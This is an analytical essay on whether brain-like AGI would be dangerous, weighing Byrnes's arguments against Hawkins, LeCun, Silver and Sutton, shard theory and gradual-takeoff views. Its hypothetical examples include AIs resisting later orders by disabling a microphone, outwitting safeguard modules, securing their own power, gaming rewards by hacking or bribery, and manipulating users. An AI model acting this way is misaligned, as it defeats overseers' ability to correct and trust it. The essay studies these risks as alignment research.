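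This view is strongest as a claim about where dangerous motives come from. People want to survive, and often to dominate, because evolution favoured ancestors who had these drives. A machine has no such ancestry, so the human example doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would have them too. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of deep learning, has said that intelligence by itself "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". If a machine had a drive, an engineer would have put it there, and an engineer who disliked the result could remove it.

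Byrnes accepts most of this, since he also thinks the cortex gets its motives from elsewhere. He and Hawkins disagree about whether designers know how to install the motive they want without also installing unwanted ones.

### A machine that only predicts

Designers could avoid that problem by building only the map. The machine would learn to predict what it sees and hears, but it would have no reward function. People would ask it questions and decide what to do with the answers. Because it wouldn't prefer any outcome to another, it would have no reason to resist being switched off or to gather resources. AI safety researchers call this kind of system "tool AI" or an "oracle".

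Byrnes once found the idea appealing but lost enthusiasm, partly because he decided it was less safe than he had thought. One of his readers suggested that training for prediction alone might eventually produce a planner inside the system, with goals of its own. But Byrnes's more important doubt is whether the machine would be capable enough to be worth having.

He thinks that ideas in the cortex become stronger by making correct predictions and by leading to reward. Without reward, a system can't choose well among ideas that make themselves true, such as "I will move my arm". If the system's predictions control its arm, that idea comes true whenever the system adopts it. "I will keep my arm still" would come true in the same way, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

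An oracle would face similar choices when thinking, even though it has no arms. A mathematician stuck on a theorem might try some small cases, look for a similar theorem, or give up on the current approach. The prediction "I will try small cases" comes true for anyone who decides to do it, and so does "I will stare at the ceiling". People learn which is worth doing because one of them tends to help. Byrnes therefore expects a machine without reward to handle questions it can answer immediately, as the early LLM GPT-3 did. He doubts that it could learn to break a hard problem into parts and abandon dead ends.

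LLMs can reason at length, but this doesn't prove him wrong, because they learned by imitating people who had goals. Those people's writing includes many examples of breaking problems down. A brain-like predictor could learn that mathematicians try small cases without ever trying them itself.

Developers have also found that training with reward adds a good deal to what models can do. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports Byrnes's view that reward matters for hard reasoning, though it doesn't show that prediction alone could never have reached that standard.

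Even if an oracle worked, Byrnes doubts that people would settle for one. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he argues that developers would regard an AI that wanted nothing as unfinished, because they want systems that can carry out long and original plans. He writes that nobody would have landed on the moon if nobody had wanted to. Hawkins seems to agree that useful machines need goals. He imagines sending robots to Mars to build a settlement, and he wouldn't want to find them "lying around in the sunlight all day".

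### The simple judge and the Mars colony

Hawkins explains how a machine could have goals by imagining a conversation between parts of the brain. The older areas say they are hungry, and the neocortex calmly offers two routes to food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. At the word "tiger", the older areas release stress hormones and reject that route. Byrnes thinks this is a good start on a design in which one part proposes plans and another judges them. He then asks what program the engineers should write for the part that judges.

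Suppose the judge has to make robots want to build a colony on Mars. If the judge were an intelligent machine that understood colonies, it would need motives that made it judge as the designers wished, so they would face the same problem with the judge as with the robots. Byrnes therefore first supposes that the judge is a fairly simple program. But the robots' plans will soon involve things that no simple program could recognise. The colony needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which nobody has brought. When a robot's artificial cortex comes up with ways to get some, the judge must favour the promising ones without knowing what a lubricant is.

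Byrnes answers that the judge can pass its ratings backwards, starting from a high rating for the colony. When the cortex represents a plan in which an oxygen machine helps to produce the colony, the judge memorises the "oxygen machine" pattern as good too. The gear then gets its rating from the oxygen machine, and the lubricant from the gear, just as walking to the kitchen got its value in the sandwich example. If the colony is rated 100 and each step back keeps 90% of the value, the oxygen machine is rated 90, the gear 81 and the lubricant about 73. The judge can now prefer a plan that yields lubricant to one that doesn't, even though it has only a pattern of activity and a number for "lubricant".

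The scheme is open to specification gaming, because somebody has to write the rule that recognises a Mars colony and rates it highly, and may leave things out. In the example, the lubricant is worth 73 whether the robot makes it from local materials or drains it from another crew's life-support system, unless the judge also gives weight to the crew. Byrnes himself imagines a machine that runs a company and whose judge counts only the share price, because the lawyers insisted on it. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two while secretly working out how to break into the stock exchange's computers and set the price itself.

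Goal misgeneralisation could also occur, with the memorised ratings drifting away from the judge's rule. Byrnes takes his example from a section of Hawkins's book on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, which Hawkins thinks it should do. But a person who overrides innate drives in favour of learned values is a learning system that has stopped wanting what its built-in rewards favour. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins recommends this for people but doesn't expect it of machines. This is a strong objection because Hawkins can't answer it by saying that a cortex has no goals.

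Byrnes's choice between a simple judge and an intelligent one with its own motives leaves out a third possibility. One reader suggested that the judge could be a complicated neural network trained only to recognise patterns, which would not need motives. Byrnes said that he was open to this and had simplified the argument for a general audience. He added that the judge could even be a tower of AGIs, each steering the next, though he didn't know what to put at the bottom. Hawkins's premise that a model of the world has no goals of its own supports the reader's suggestion, because it implies that a judge could have a good model of the world without having goals.

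Any trained judge could still be exploited. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes imagines paying a resourceful person to spend years learning to get high scores from an LLM judge. He expects she would become an expert at tricking it. Designers could penalise plans that differed too much from familiar ones, but new ideas are a large part of what people want from such a machine. Byrnes thinks the designers would be disappointed with the results and gradually reduce the penalty.

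The podcaster Sam Harris raised a broader version of this worry with Hawkins, saying that there must be countless ways to stumble into danger with something so complex. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog account of their conversation, Hawkins agreed that there was risk but denied that it was existential, because the machines would have only the brain that people gave them. His answer addresses drives that the designers leave out, but not mistakes in the ones they include.

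### Safety features and later orders

Hawkins also expects designers to build in safeguards, as they do in other products. He normally controls his car with the pedals, but if it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, it overrides him and brakes. He thinks intelligent machines could have similar built-in behaviours.

Byrnes supports such safeguards, especially early in training, when a clumsy system might do harm by accident. But an AI, unlike a car with brakes, might look for ways around them. Suppose engineers add a module that detects and blocks any attempt by an AI to copy its source code. If the AI wanted copies of itself, it would look for a method that the module missed, and it would be much more intelligent than the module. In the long run, the safeguard would work only if the AI wanted it to. Such an AI would repair the module if it broke, but its designers would first have to know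 how to make it want that.

The other option is a barrier that no intelligence could get through. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, and colleagues have described one with several layers of airtight boxes, laser interlocks and metal cages that block radio signals. Byrnes grants that it might work, but building it would be very different from fitting a car with automatic brakes.

Hawkins also asks why anyone would design a machine that accepted its first request and then ignored all the others, like the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water after the apprentice wants it to stop. Byrnes answers that this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Russell's coffee-fetching robot sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. Its judge still scores plans by whether coffee arrives, because the new order can't change the robot's goal until the robot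 hears it. Switching off the microphone leads to coffee and listening doesn't, so the robot switches off the microphone.

Designers could try to make following orders the goal from the start. Byrnes thinks it is too strong to say that a machine with an objective will always prevent people from stopping it, and he gives "do whatever the human overseer wants you to do" as a possible exception. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to write that objective into a judge. Hawkins is confident for a separate reason: he thinks a rogue machine could not seize enough resources to hold off every attempt to stop it. His argument doesn't depend on the machine's goals.

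### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun has described what the judge might contain in more detail than Hawkins. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches a brain-inspired system that plans with a world model and chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. An "intrinsic cost" module computes a single number for the system's discomfort in its present situation or an imagined one. Engineers write this module in advance, and neither learning nor outside interference can alter it. A second module, the "trainable critic", learns to predict future discomfort. In the earlier table's terms, the intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic is a value function.

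In later lectures LeCun calls the safety terms "guardrail objectives", which the system would have to satisfy while doing the user's task. Suppose a delivery robot can push through a crowd or wait for it to clear. Pushing through carries a penalty of 2 for time and 6 for the pain of the people the robot is likely to knock into. Waiting carries a penalty of 4 for time and none for pain. The robot waits because its total penalty is then 4 instead of 8. If the pain term is accurate and large enough, the robot will avoid hurting people whatever its task.

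LeCun suggests giving the AI a mixture of drives. Some resemble hunger, pain and curiosity, while others are social, such as finding human company and praise rewarding, enjoying the joy of people nearby and disliking their pain. He has described the resulting AI as "controllable and steerable", and he regards its safety as an engineering problem like the safety of cars or aircraft. The comparison has some merit, because aircraft became safe through long testing and many small improvements, without anyone first proving that no aeroplane would ever crash.

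Byrnes replied in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the self-regarding drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes having a low battery, and suspects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity would have similar effects. Leaving these drives out wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and because instrumental convergence also applies to a goal like designing a better solar cell.

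LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. He supposes that engineers would pay people to watch video from the robot and score it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. They would train a network to reproduce the scores, then freeze it and put it in the cost module. The network might give a nearly perfect score to a world in which people lay strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the machine for keeping the drug flowing. In a milder example, a robot with a drive to see happy people starts making films of them. As it adjusts the picture, it finds strange textures that the frozen network scores higher than it could score any real person.

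Planning makes such errors more likely to matter. A judge that is wrong about one plan in a million will seem reliable to someone who checks a few hundred. But if a planner considers ten million plans, the judge will be wrong about ten or so of them. If it rates even one of those far too highly, the planner will tend to choose that plan.

A commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's concepts as input, not raw video as Byrnes had assumed. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network cope with new situations, but he thought it would make the labelling harder. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, the right score depends on which of those facts the machine is considering, and the labellers may not be able to tell. The concepts would also change as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed the same. This last difficulty is harder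 to dismiss than the heroin example, because it comes from combining a learning world model with a fixed cost module and doesn't depend on how Byrnes fills in the details.

Another commenter would address this by making the rest of the system learn slowly too. The high-level parts of the world model might change very little over five years, giving engineers and the public time to keep up. Slow learning would probably make the system safer, but the system would also lose much of the ability to master new fields that makes AGI attractive. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which came out of the same discussion, suggests other changes to LeCun's design to meet Byrnes's objections.

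LeCun doesn't seem to have responded to Byrnes's argument. In a 2025 comment, Byrnes said he was fairly sure LeCun knew about the essay but had not replied, and that LeCun still said he had a great plan for alignment.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton propose a reward system that changes in response to people's reactions. They expect AI to surpass human abilities by learning mainly from its own experience, with rewards based on the results of its actions. For example, the system would reward a cake recipe after asking people whether the cake was tasty. Under current practice, an expert would rate the recipe before anyone baked it.

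The user would choose the goal and help to correct it. If someone asks to get fitter, a neural network turns the request into a reward based on measurements such as sleep, steps and heart rate. In a simple version, the reward might be

R = *a* × (hours of sleep) + *b* × (steps taken) − *c* × (resting heart rate)

The AI learns to do whatever raises R. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and a second learning process uses the answers to adjust *a*, *b* and *c*. If the AI pushes the user to walk so much that they complain of exhaustion, the second process lowers *b*. A small amount of human feedback can thus guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

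Unlike with LeCun's fixed module, a mistake in the first version could be corrected later, because the reward can change. Silver and Sutton give the example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern would change its reward long before it got that far, much as people revise the goals they set for one another when somebody exploits them. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene with agents that act on their own for long periods.

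Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), goes through their examples. An AI rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. An AI with five years to teach someone Spanish could raise the exam result by bribing the examiner. He argues that changing how the measurements are weighted wouldn't help if every possible setting rewards something terrible. He calls the range of choices for combining 100 measurements "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If the user's satisfaction were the final reward, the AI could gain by threatening or manipulating the user.

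One reader thought AI researchers would reasonably find this unconvincing, because while the AI's values were forming, it would be too weak to force anyone to praise it, and any attempt would earn it negative feedback. This answers the cruder examples well. The user would be unlikely to miss a threat, and an AI marked down for every threat would probably come to rate threats badly. The objection is weaker against flattery or deception that the user never notices, since feedback can't penalise those.

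Designers could also limit the AI to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might remove most of the incentive to seize power. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months and years, and Byrnes thinks they are right that AGI will need such goals. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied a training method called MONA, which is meant to prevent AI from using effective strategies that people don't understand, but Silver and Sutton consider the discovery of such strategies a benefit of their approach.

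Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress and change its behaviour. But he didn't "want to claim that we have the answers", and said that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research. So he and Byrnes agree that the problem is unsolved, although Byrnes doesn't think the proposal even points towards a solution. The work is going ahead anyway, and Byrnes's 2026 essay lists new AI laboratories associated with Silver, Sutton and LeCun.

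Sutton answered Byrnes on X within a day or so, and Byrnes replied to him there. In public, Sutton has mostly questioned whether people should be afraid at all. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him telling a conference that certain organisations and people stoke the fear and benefit from it. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI autonomy one day. Hawkins's case for safety depends on people choosing a machine's goals and being able to change them, which the autonomy Sutton has in mind might prevent.

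## The case that it could be raised or built to share human values

Hawkins, LeCun and Silver all expect people to choose an AI's goals. Other researchers take more hope from how humans come to have goals.

### People as an existence proof

Humans are general intelligences whose brains are trained by fairly crude rewards, such as the taste of sugar, the pain of a burn and the pleasure of a smile. None of these rewards is specifically for keeping humanity alive, yet most people don't want to kill everyone. So at least one combination of reward and experience produces minds that are very capable and mostly decent. An AI that learned the same way might turn out similarly.

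Byrnes accepts a good part of this. He points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that people care about other things besides distant outcomes, yet societies of people invented language, science and the world economy from scratch, so great achievements don't require pure ruthlessness. He also rejects the idea that people are kind only when it benefits them. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines a retired hospice nurse, Alice, who is snowed in with her dying daughter Beth and knows that nobody will ever find out what she does. She could torture Beth out of curiosity, go and do the dishes, or try to make her feel comfortable and loved. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of women like Alice would comfort her. The commenter he was answering agreed that such concern exists but thought it too weak to do much against other incentives,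 and noted that many people decide not to look after their parents.

Byrnes calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof". Perhaps a kind person develops only with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, conditions that would be impractical to arrange for an AI. Those who draw hope from the example also disagree about what makes people kind. Some credit the way people learn from their surroundings, while others credit innate social drives and want to copy them in AI.

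### Values that form through learning

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, proposed "shard theory" in 2022 to explain how human values form. Like Byrnes, they assume that most of the brain starts without knowledge and learns partly from reward. In one of their examples, a baby drinks from a pouch of juice. The sugar is rewarding, so the brain strengthens whatever activity led to the drink, at first perhaps grabbing juice that is within reach. Later it strengthens crawling towards juice, and then plans for getting some. By then the child has a lasting tendency to steer towards juice in situations that bring it to mind. Turner and Pope call this tendency a shard. An adult has many shards, including some concerned with friends and family, and they compete or combine to determine what the person does.

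On this account, people mostly come to value the things their brains were dealing with when reward arrived, not reward itself. Turner made the general case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). One of the simplest reinforcement learning methods changes a network after each action as follows:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the strengths of the network's connections, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that would make the action more likely. The reward R and the step size α determine only how far to move in that direction. The rule does not require the network to represent R or have it as a goal.

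Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the habits that got the rubbish there. Eventually the AI understands the button and could press it itself, which would make it more likely to press the button again. But it has no obvious reason to want that, because training has strengthened only its thoughts about rubbish.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. A brain-like AGI would plan with one, and its value function would learn to predict reward. The AGI might therefore work out what the button does and rate pressing it highly before ever trying it. But its learned values could instead attach to things like a sandwich or a sweater rather than to reward itself. Turner's argument is a good reason to doubt that a brain-like AGI *must* seek reward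 for its own sake. It is much weaker evidence that the AGI would value people, because an AI that valued clean floors could be as indifferent to human life as one that valued its button.

Pope went further in 2023, in a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, and put the chance of doom at around 5%. In the interview, Yudkowsky had again compared AI training with evolution, this time using a taste for ice cream as the example of an unwanted result. Pope answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't select for caring about it, and it couldn't select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. He argued that AI developers can show a system what people value during training and penalise unwanted tastes as they appear. His advice amounts to not rewarding AIs for bad actions.

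He also thinks human values come from a fairly simple learning process applied to rich experience, and that deep learning works on similar principles. Such a process tends to produce many values at once. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could get an AI to pursue even a simple goal, such as duplicating a strawberry, without disaster. Pope replies that people don't acquire single-minded goals like that either, and that it would be easier to start with an AI that has broader goals and then direct it to duplicate the strawberry. Later in 2023, he and Nora Belrose argued that developers have an advantage over parents, because they can inspect and alter every connection in a network.

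Pope was defending the AI methods of his day, and his confidence came partly from their training on human writing. A brain-like AGI wouldn't get its behaviour that way. The claim that carries over is that a learner trained by reward can pick up the values around it, if its trainers reward the right things. One reader asked what would happen if somebody rewarded the wrong things. Careful trainers would have a similar problem with bad actions they failed to notice.

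*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests how a learner might come to care about people with less help from its trainers. People constantly simulate one another to get along, including absent people whose opinions they have absorbed. According to the hypothesis, simulating people is enough to produce a weak wish to give them what they want, which would explain why doing a stranger a favor often feels pleasant. An AI that became better at modelling people would then also come closer to caring about them. But the wish would have to be strong enough to outweigh other motives, as the example of hunters and soldiers shows.

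### Whether a good upbringing is enough

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series (revised January 2026), Byrnes discusses whether an AGI could be raised in a loving family to have human values, if values come from experience. He notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees affectionately from birth, and that the animals have often maimed someone. He quotes an old essay by Yudkowsky, who wrote that kindness "is not sneezed into an AI". A child who grows up kind because its parents were kind is showing a response that evolution built in, and designers would have to build that response into an AI too.

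According to *Endogenous alignment* (2026), adults teach children from about the age of one to say "please" and not to hit, mostly with rewards and punishments. The essay argues that this teaching works because children already have instincts that make them responsive to it.

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that children might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward, just as infants might learn that hidden objects still exist because everyone around them takes it for granted. Byrnes answered that there is no culture where people are honest merely because lying has never occurred to them. He said people choose whether to be kind each time they deal with someone, and the choice depends on what they want. The reader largely conceded, but still thought early culture might help shape people's social drives.

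Byrnes also doubts that the effects of an upbringing would last. Parents often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, but after some years in a distant city, the grown child may find that different habits and beliefs suit them better. Programmers could likewise choose an AGI's childhood, but it would keep learning in a world they didn't control. If its only innate reward were the balance of a bank account, and its carers paid it to share, it would learn to share. Once it could earn money elsewhere, sharing would bring it nothing and the habit would probably fade.

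He considers this only a first approximation. People from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and severe childhood neglect can cause terrible harm. An AGI might act irreversibly before it had outgrown its upbringing, or change its own code to preserve its early values. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* added that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Designers could also leave out the drives that push children towards independence, such as whatever makes a compliant toddler start saying "no" to everything. All this suggests that childhood could matter more for an AGI than the comparison with grown children implies, though anything that makes early values durable would also preserve bad ones.

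Raising an AGI would also be slow. Byrnes thinks computers might run a brain-like learning algorithm 1,000 times faster than a brain, in which case 20 years of experience would take about a week. If the upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation with people, those hours alone would take about seven months, and developers might have to repeat the training many times. Ten copies could talk to ten people at once and pool what they learned, cutting the seven months to three weeks, but a competitor that skipped the conversations would still finish sooner. Byrnes suggests the AGI could learn mostly by watching people on video, which developers can speed up.

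### Copying the drives behind kindness

*Two paths forward* calls the second version "social-instinct AGI". Researchers would first work out which innate drives underlie human social and moral feelings. Designers would then edit those drives, put them in the AGI's reward function and give the AGI suitable experience. They wouldn't need to know the finished system's exact goals, because they would trust it based on their understanding of how those goals had formed. Byrnes contrasts this with "controlled AGI", in which designers try to install a particular goal they have chosen. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

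In 2017, Jilk and colleagues similarly proposed raising an AGI in a human family, but only after giving it human social instincts. Byrnes agrees that a family would probably work once the AGI had those instincts, though he doubts that it is necessary or practical. According to Asterisk's essay on his work, some of the most useful ideas about alignment are likely to come from studying how the brain's steering system trains its learner.

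Designers could make such an AGI better than a person by editing its drives. Byrnes would want to remove rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. He believes that compassion for friends depends on different circuits from the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering, so designers could strengthen the first beyond anything found in humans and eliminate the second. But he expects side effects. People seem to understand one another partly by briefly feeling what the other person feels, so an AI incapable of spite might understand spiteful people less well. Some good and bad social drives may also be impossible to separate.

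In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes revised the plan to concentrate on two drives. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval reward", described in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), makes people want others to like them and what they are doing. Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful planner, which might put everyone on heroin drips, an example from Byrnes's reply to LeCun. He thinks approval reward would restrain such a planner, because in people it grows into pride, a self-image and respect for what others want, which lead them to follow norms even when nobody is watching.

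He would most like to use these drives to make what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". This AGI would try to understand the dangers of superintelligence and explain the options to people, who would decide what to do. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem worse. An AI that simply wanted to be helpful might flatter people, since people rarely see someone who keeps pressing an unwelcome point as kind.

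A reader asked whether human nerds are really seeking status, in which case Byrnes would be copying the wrong motive. Byrnes replied that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them. He thinks approval reward produces both pride and status-seeking, and that pride is not just a hidden means of gaining status.

### Human variation and minds outside the human range

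The human example includes people who feel little for others. If ordinary genetic variation and experience can produce such people, a designer working from an incomplete copy of human drives could accidentally produce a similarly unfeeling AI.

The example of ordinary people is a problem too. Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* brought up Caesar's conquest of Gaul, Belgian rule in the Congo and factory farming. Byrnes answered that a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath, but he "heartily" agreed that an AI could also be callous towards people without being a sociopath. This is a large concession to critics of the human example, because the extinction argument requires only indifference. An AGI with human-like concern would still have to extend that concern to humans. People disagree about whether the feelings of flies matter,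 and almost nobody worries about bacteria.

*Two paths forward* distinguishes an easy argument for the safety of a social-instinct AGI from a hard one. The easy argument is that the AGI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of people is true of it. The hard argument would explain exactly how innate drives and experience combine to form moral feelings, and then predict what a different combination would produce. Byrnes says the hard argument would take a textbook that nobody has written, but that designers will need it.

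An AGI is unlikely to have a human childhood. Researchers might understand only the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour, and the system could have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Byrnes doesn't know how greater intelligence would affect its motives, and he sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. For example, he admires the mathematician Emmy Noether as a person as well as for her work, but has only contempt for the physicist William Shockley.

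One reply is that the AGI doesn't have to resemble a person. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets, which would be a more modest target than human nature as a whole. According to the essay, though, an AI with long-term goals might still look for a harmful plan that its scruples happened to allow.

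### Decency and power

Human decency has developed mostly among people who could resist or punish one another. Byrnes was long undecided about whether decency would survive in a being far more powerful than everyone else. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents his thinking as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could detect, so it would have no such scene to picture. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught even by people who wouldn't mind the lie, yet hardly cares if he annoys someone by disagreeing in public, provided he is sure he is right. He seems to be protecting his idea of himself as honest and correct. People can also care how they would look to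 Jesus or to a cartoon character, and no amount of power would let them manipulate a cartoon character into admiring them.

The pessimist answers that people tend to start thinking or behaving badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he says stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great though not absolute power. Perhaps designers could also find and adjust whatever makes people depend on occasional correction by others. Byrnes concludes that some motives survive extreme differences in power, but only if the system is set up the right way. A single ruler is weak evidence for that, particularly one whose power had limits.

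The commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* were divided as well. One suspected that people learn to cooperate partly because those around them have similar abilities, which would not be true of a superintelligence among humans. Another argued that even history's most powerful rulers had to fear losing power and dying. Someone with an obedient superintelligence would have much less to fear and could help everyone while giving up almost nothing, so a slight preference for helping over harming would be enough. This commenter also worried that a sadist in that position could create a future worse than death. The argument about helping might apply to an AGI with human drives, but only if people's welfare didn't get in the way of something it wanted more.

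Copying makes any flaw more serious. A callous person in a population of a million meets many others who will object, but a million copies of a callous AGI would all start out callous.

The pessimist also worries that an AGI that wants people to feel bliss and respects social norms might gradually shift those norms, perhaps without intending to, until they permitted the heroin drips. The optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on the strength of sympathy reward, which could be so strong that it overwhelms everything else or too weak to have any effect. He expects a workable range in between, but he doesn't know where it lies.

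### Evidence that would favour one version

People who lack normal social reactions from an early age would be a good test of whether learning can create concern for others without special drives. If they usually came to care about others when raised by kind and careful parents, that would be evidence that it can. If they learned only to understand other people and follow the rules, that would suggest designers need to copy the drives.

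Studies of adopted children could show how long the effects of upbringing last. Finding that upbringing strongly influences how adults treat others would make it more plausible that an AGI could be raised well, while finding a weak influence would support Byrnes's comparison with grown children. Evidence that extreme neglect harms children is less helpful, because both views accept that a child needs some care.

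Copying human social instincts into an AI would look more practical if neuroscientists found small innate circuits that produce compassion and could be separated from those that produce spite. It would look much harder if compassion turned out to depend on learning spread throughout the cortex. Research on how people behave when they have great power, or are certain that nobody will find out, is relevant both to copying these instincts and to raising an AI well. If most people stay decent only because others can stop them, neither a good upbringing nor a faithful copy of human drives would make a superintelligence safe.

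## The case that it would arrive gradually or after other powerful AI

An AGI that cared nothing for people would be less dangerous if it arrived slowly. Developers could study weak versions before building strong ones, and other AI systems might already be capable enough to help contain it. The takeoff (the transition from AI of limited importance to superintelligence) therefore affects the argument's premises that nobody would correct an indifferent system in time and that it could overpower everyone else.

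### Thirty person-years or fewer

In the 2025 essay that precedes *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He counts from when such a system first does something impressive that LLMs can't do, such as making a real contribution to AI research or opening up a large new market. He estimates the calendar time at between zero and about two years. It could be zero because a single training run might carry a system past both points in the same week.

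The resulting system might have no answer to a question about a subject its training hadn't covered, such as cryptocurrency. Byrnes expects that it could then spend a day reading and trying out code, and end up understanding the subject better than any human expert.

Many people who predict a fast takeoff think AI will cause it by improving itself. Byrnes doesn't need that assumption, and he explains why with a formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014:

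rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*AI 2027*, a forecast by other researchers, also predicts that the world will change within months, but it assumes high recalcitrance, meaning that AI is hard to improve. By Byrnes's account, it estimates that the work he expects to take 30 person-years or fewer would take millions. If the work took 3 million person-years, 10,000 researchers would need 300 years, so only an enormous workforce of AIs could do it quickly. If it took 30, a team of 15 could finish in two years without help from AI.

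Byrnes agrees that AIs might help towards the end of the process and shorten it. He doesn't think this matters much, because the ability that made a system excellent at AI research would make it excellent at everything else, so the dangerous system would already exist by then.

### The AlphaZero analogy

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Byrnes says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

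Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to follow the same pattern because it wouldn't get its abilities by imitating human writing. An LLM becomes useful early by imitating people, then has less and less left to imitate, whereas a brain-like system has to work out language and everything else for itself. He argues that any flaw serious enough to keep such a system from reaching superintelligence would probably also have kept it from becoming useful.

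Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). But a Go program can play millions of games at almost no cost, and the rules determine who won. One critic of Byrnes's view pointed out that in most fields data is limited and failed experiments are expensive. For example, an AI learning to run companies can't practice by letting a million of them go bankrupt.

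In a long reply to Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt noted that programs took many years to pass through the human range at both chess and Go. He also noted that in one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a close predecessor of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40. By then it had used less than three times as much computing as it had by hour 15, though Greenblatt warned that comparisons within a single run can make progress look too fast.

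He estimated overall that each tenfold increase in computing improved a Go program by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the middle of the field, to strongly superhuman play, at 7.5, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once systems were matching top humans. If that rate held for the whole 5.5 standard deviations, the same improvement would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times as much computing. A company might manage a 30-fold increase in one step, but a 40,000-fold increase would probably take years of building data centres or improving algorithms.

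### The demand for a bottleneck

Byrnes lists several ways to improve a brain-like system once it reaches human level. Developers could add neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, copy it, or let the copies pool what they learn. A gradualist can reply that developers would use these methods before that point, to make up for a system's faults. A system that learned poorly but ran 100 times faster than a brain might be useful long before anyone built one that learned well, so speed would not cause a sudden jump later.

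Byrnes accepts that this could be true of any one advantage, but not of all of them. For progress to be slow, something the system needs must take a long time to supply. The shortage must let the system become impressive but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes says he can't see what the missing thing would be.

His failure to think of a bottleneck isn't strong evidence that there is none, since nobody yet knows the algorithm whose bottlenecks he is trying to list. Greenblatt also suggested efficiency as a bottleneck. The first system to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would then have to bring that down. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, which would take nearly seven years if efficiency doubled every eight months, as one published estimate for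 LLMs has it.

Greenblatt therefore expects the first important versions to run on huge clusters of chips. He thinks somebody would train a far less efficient system, capable of automating large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip, which is roughly the hardware Byrnes has in mind for human-level AGI. So people would have seen brain-like AI, and probably used it, before it became cheap.

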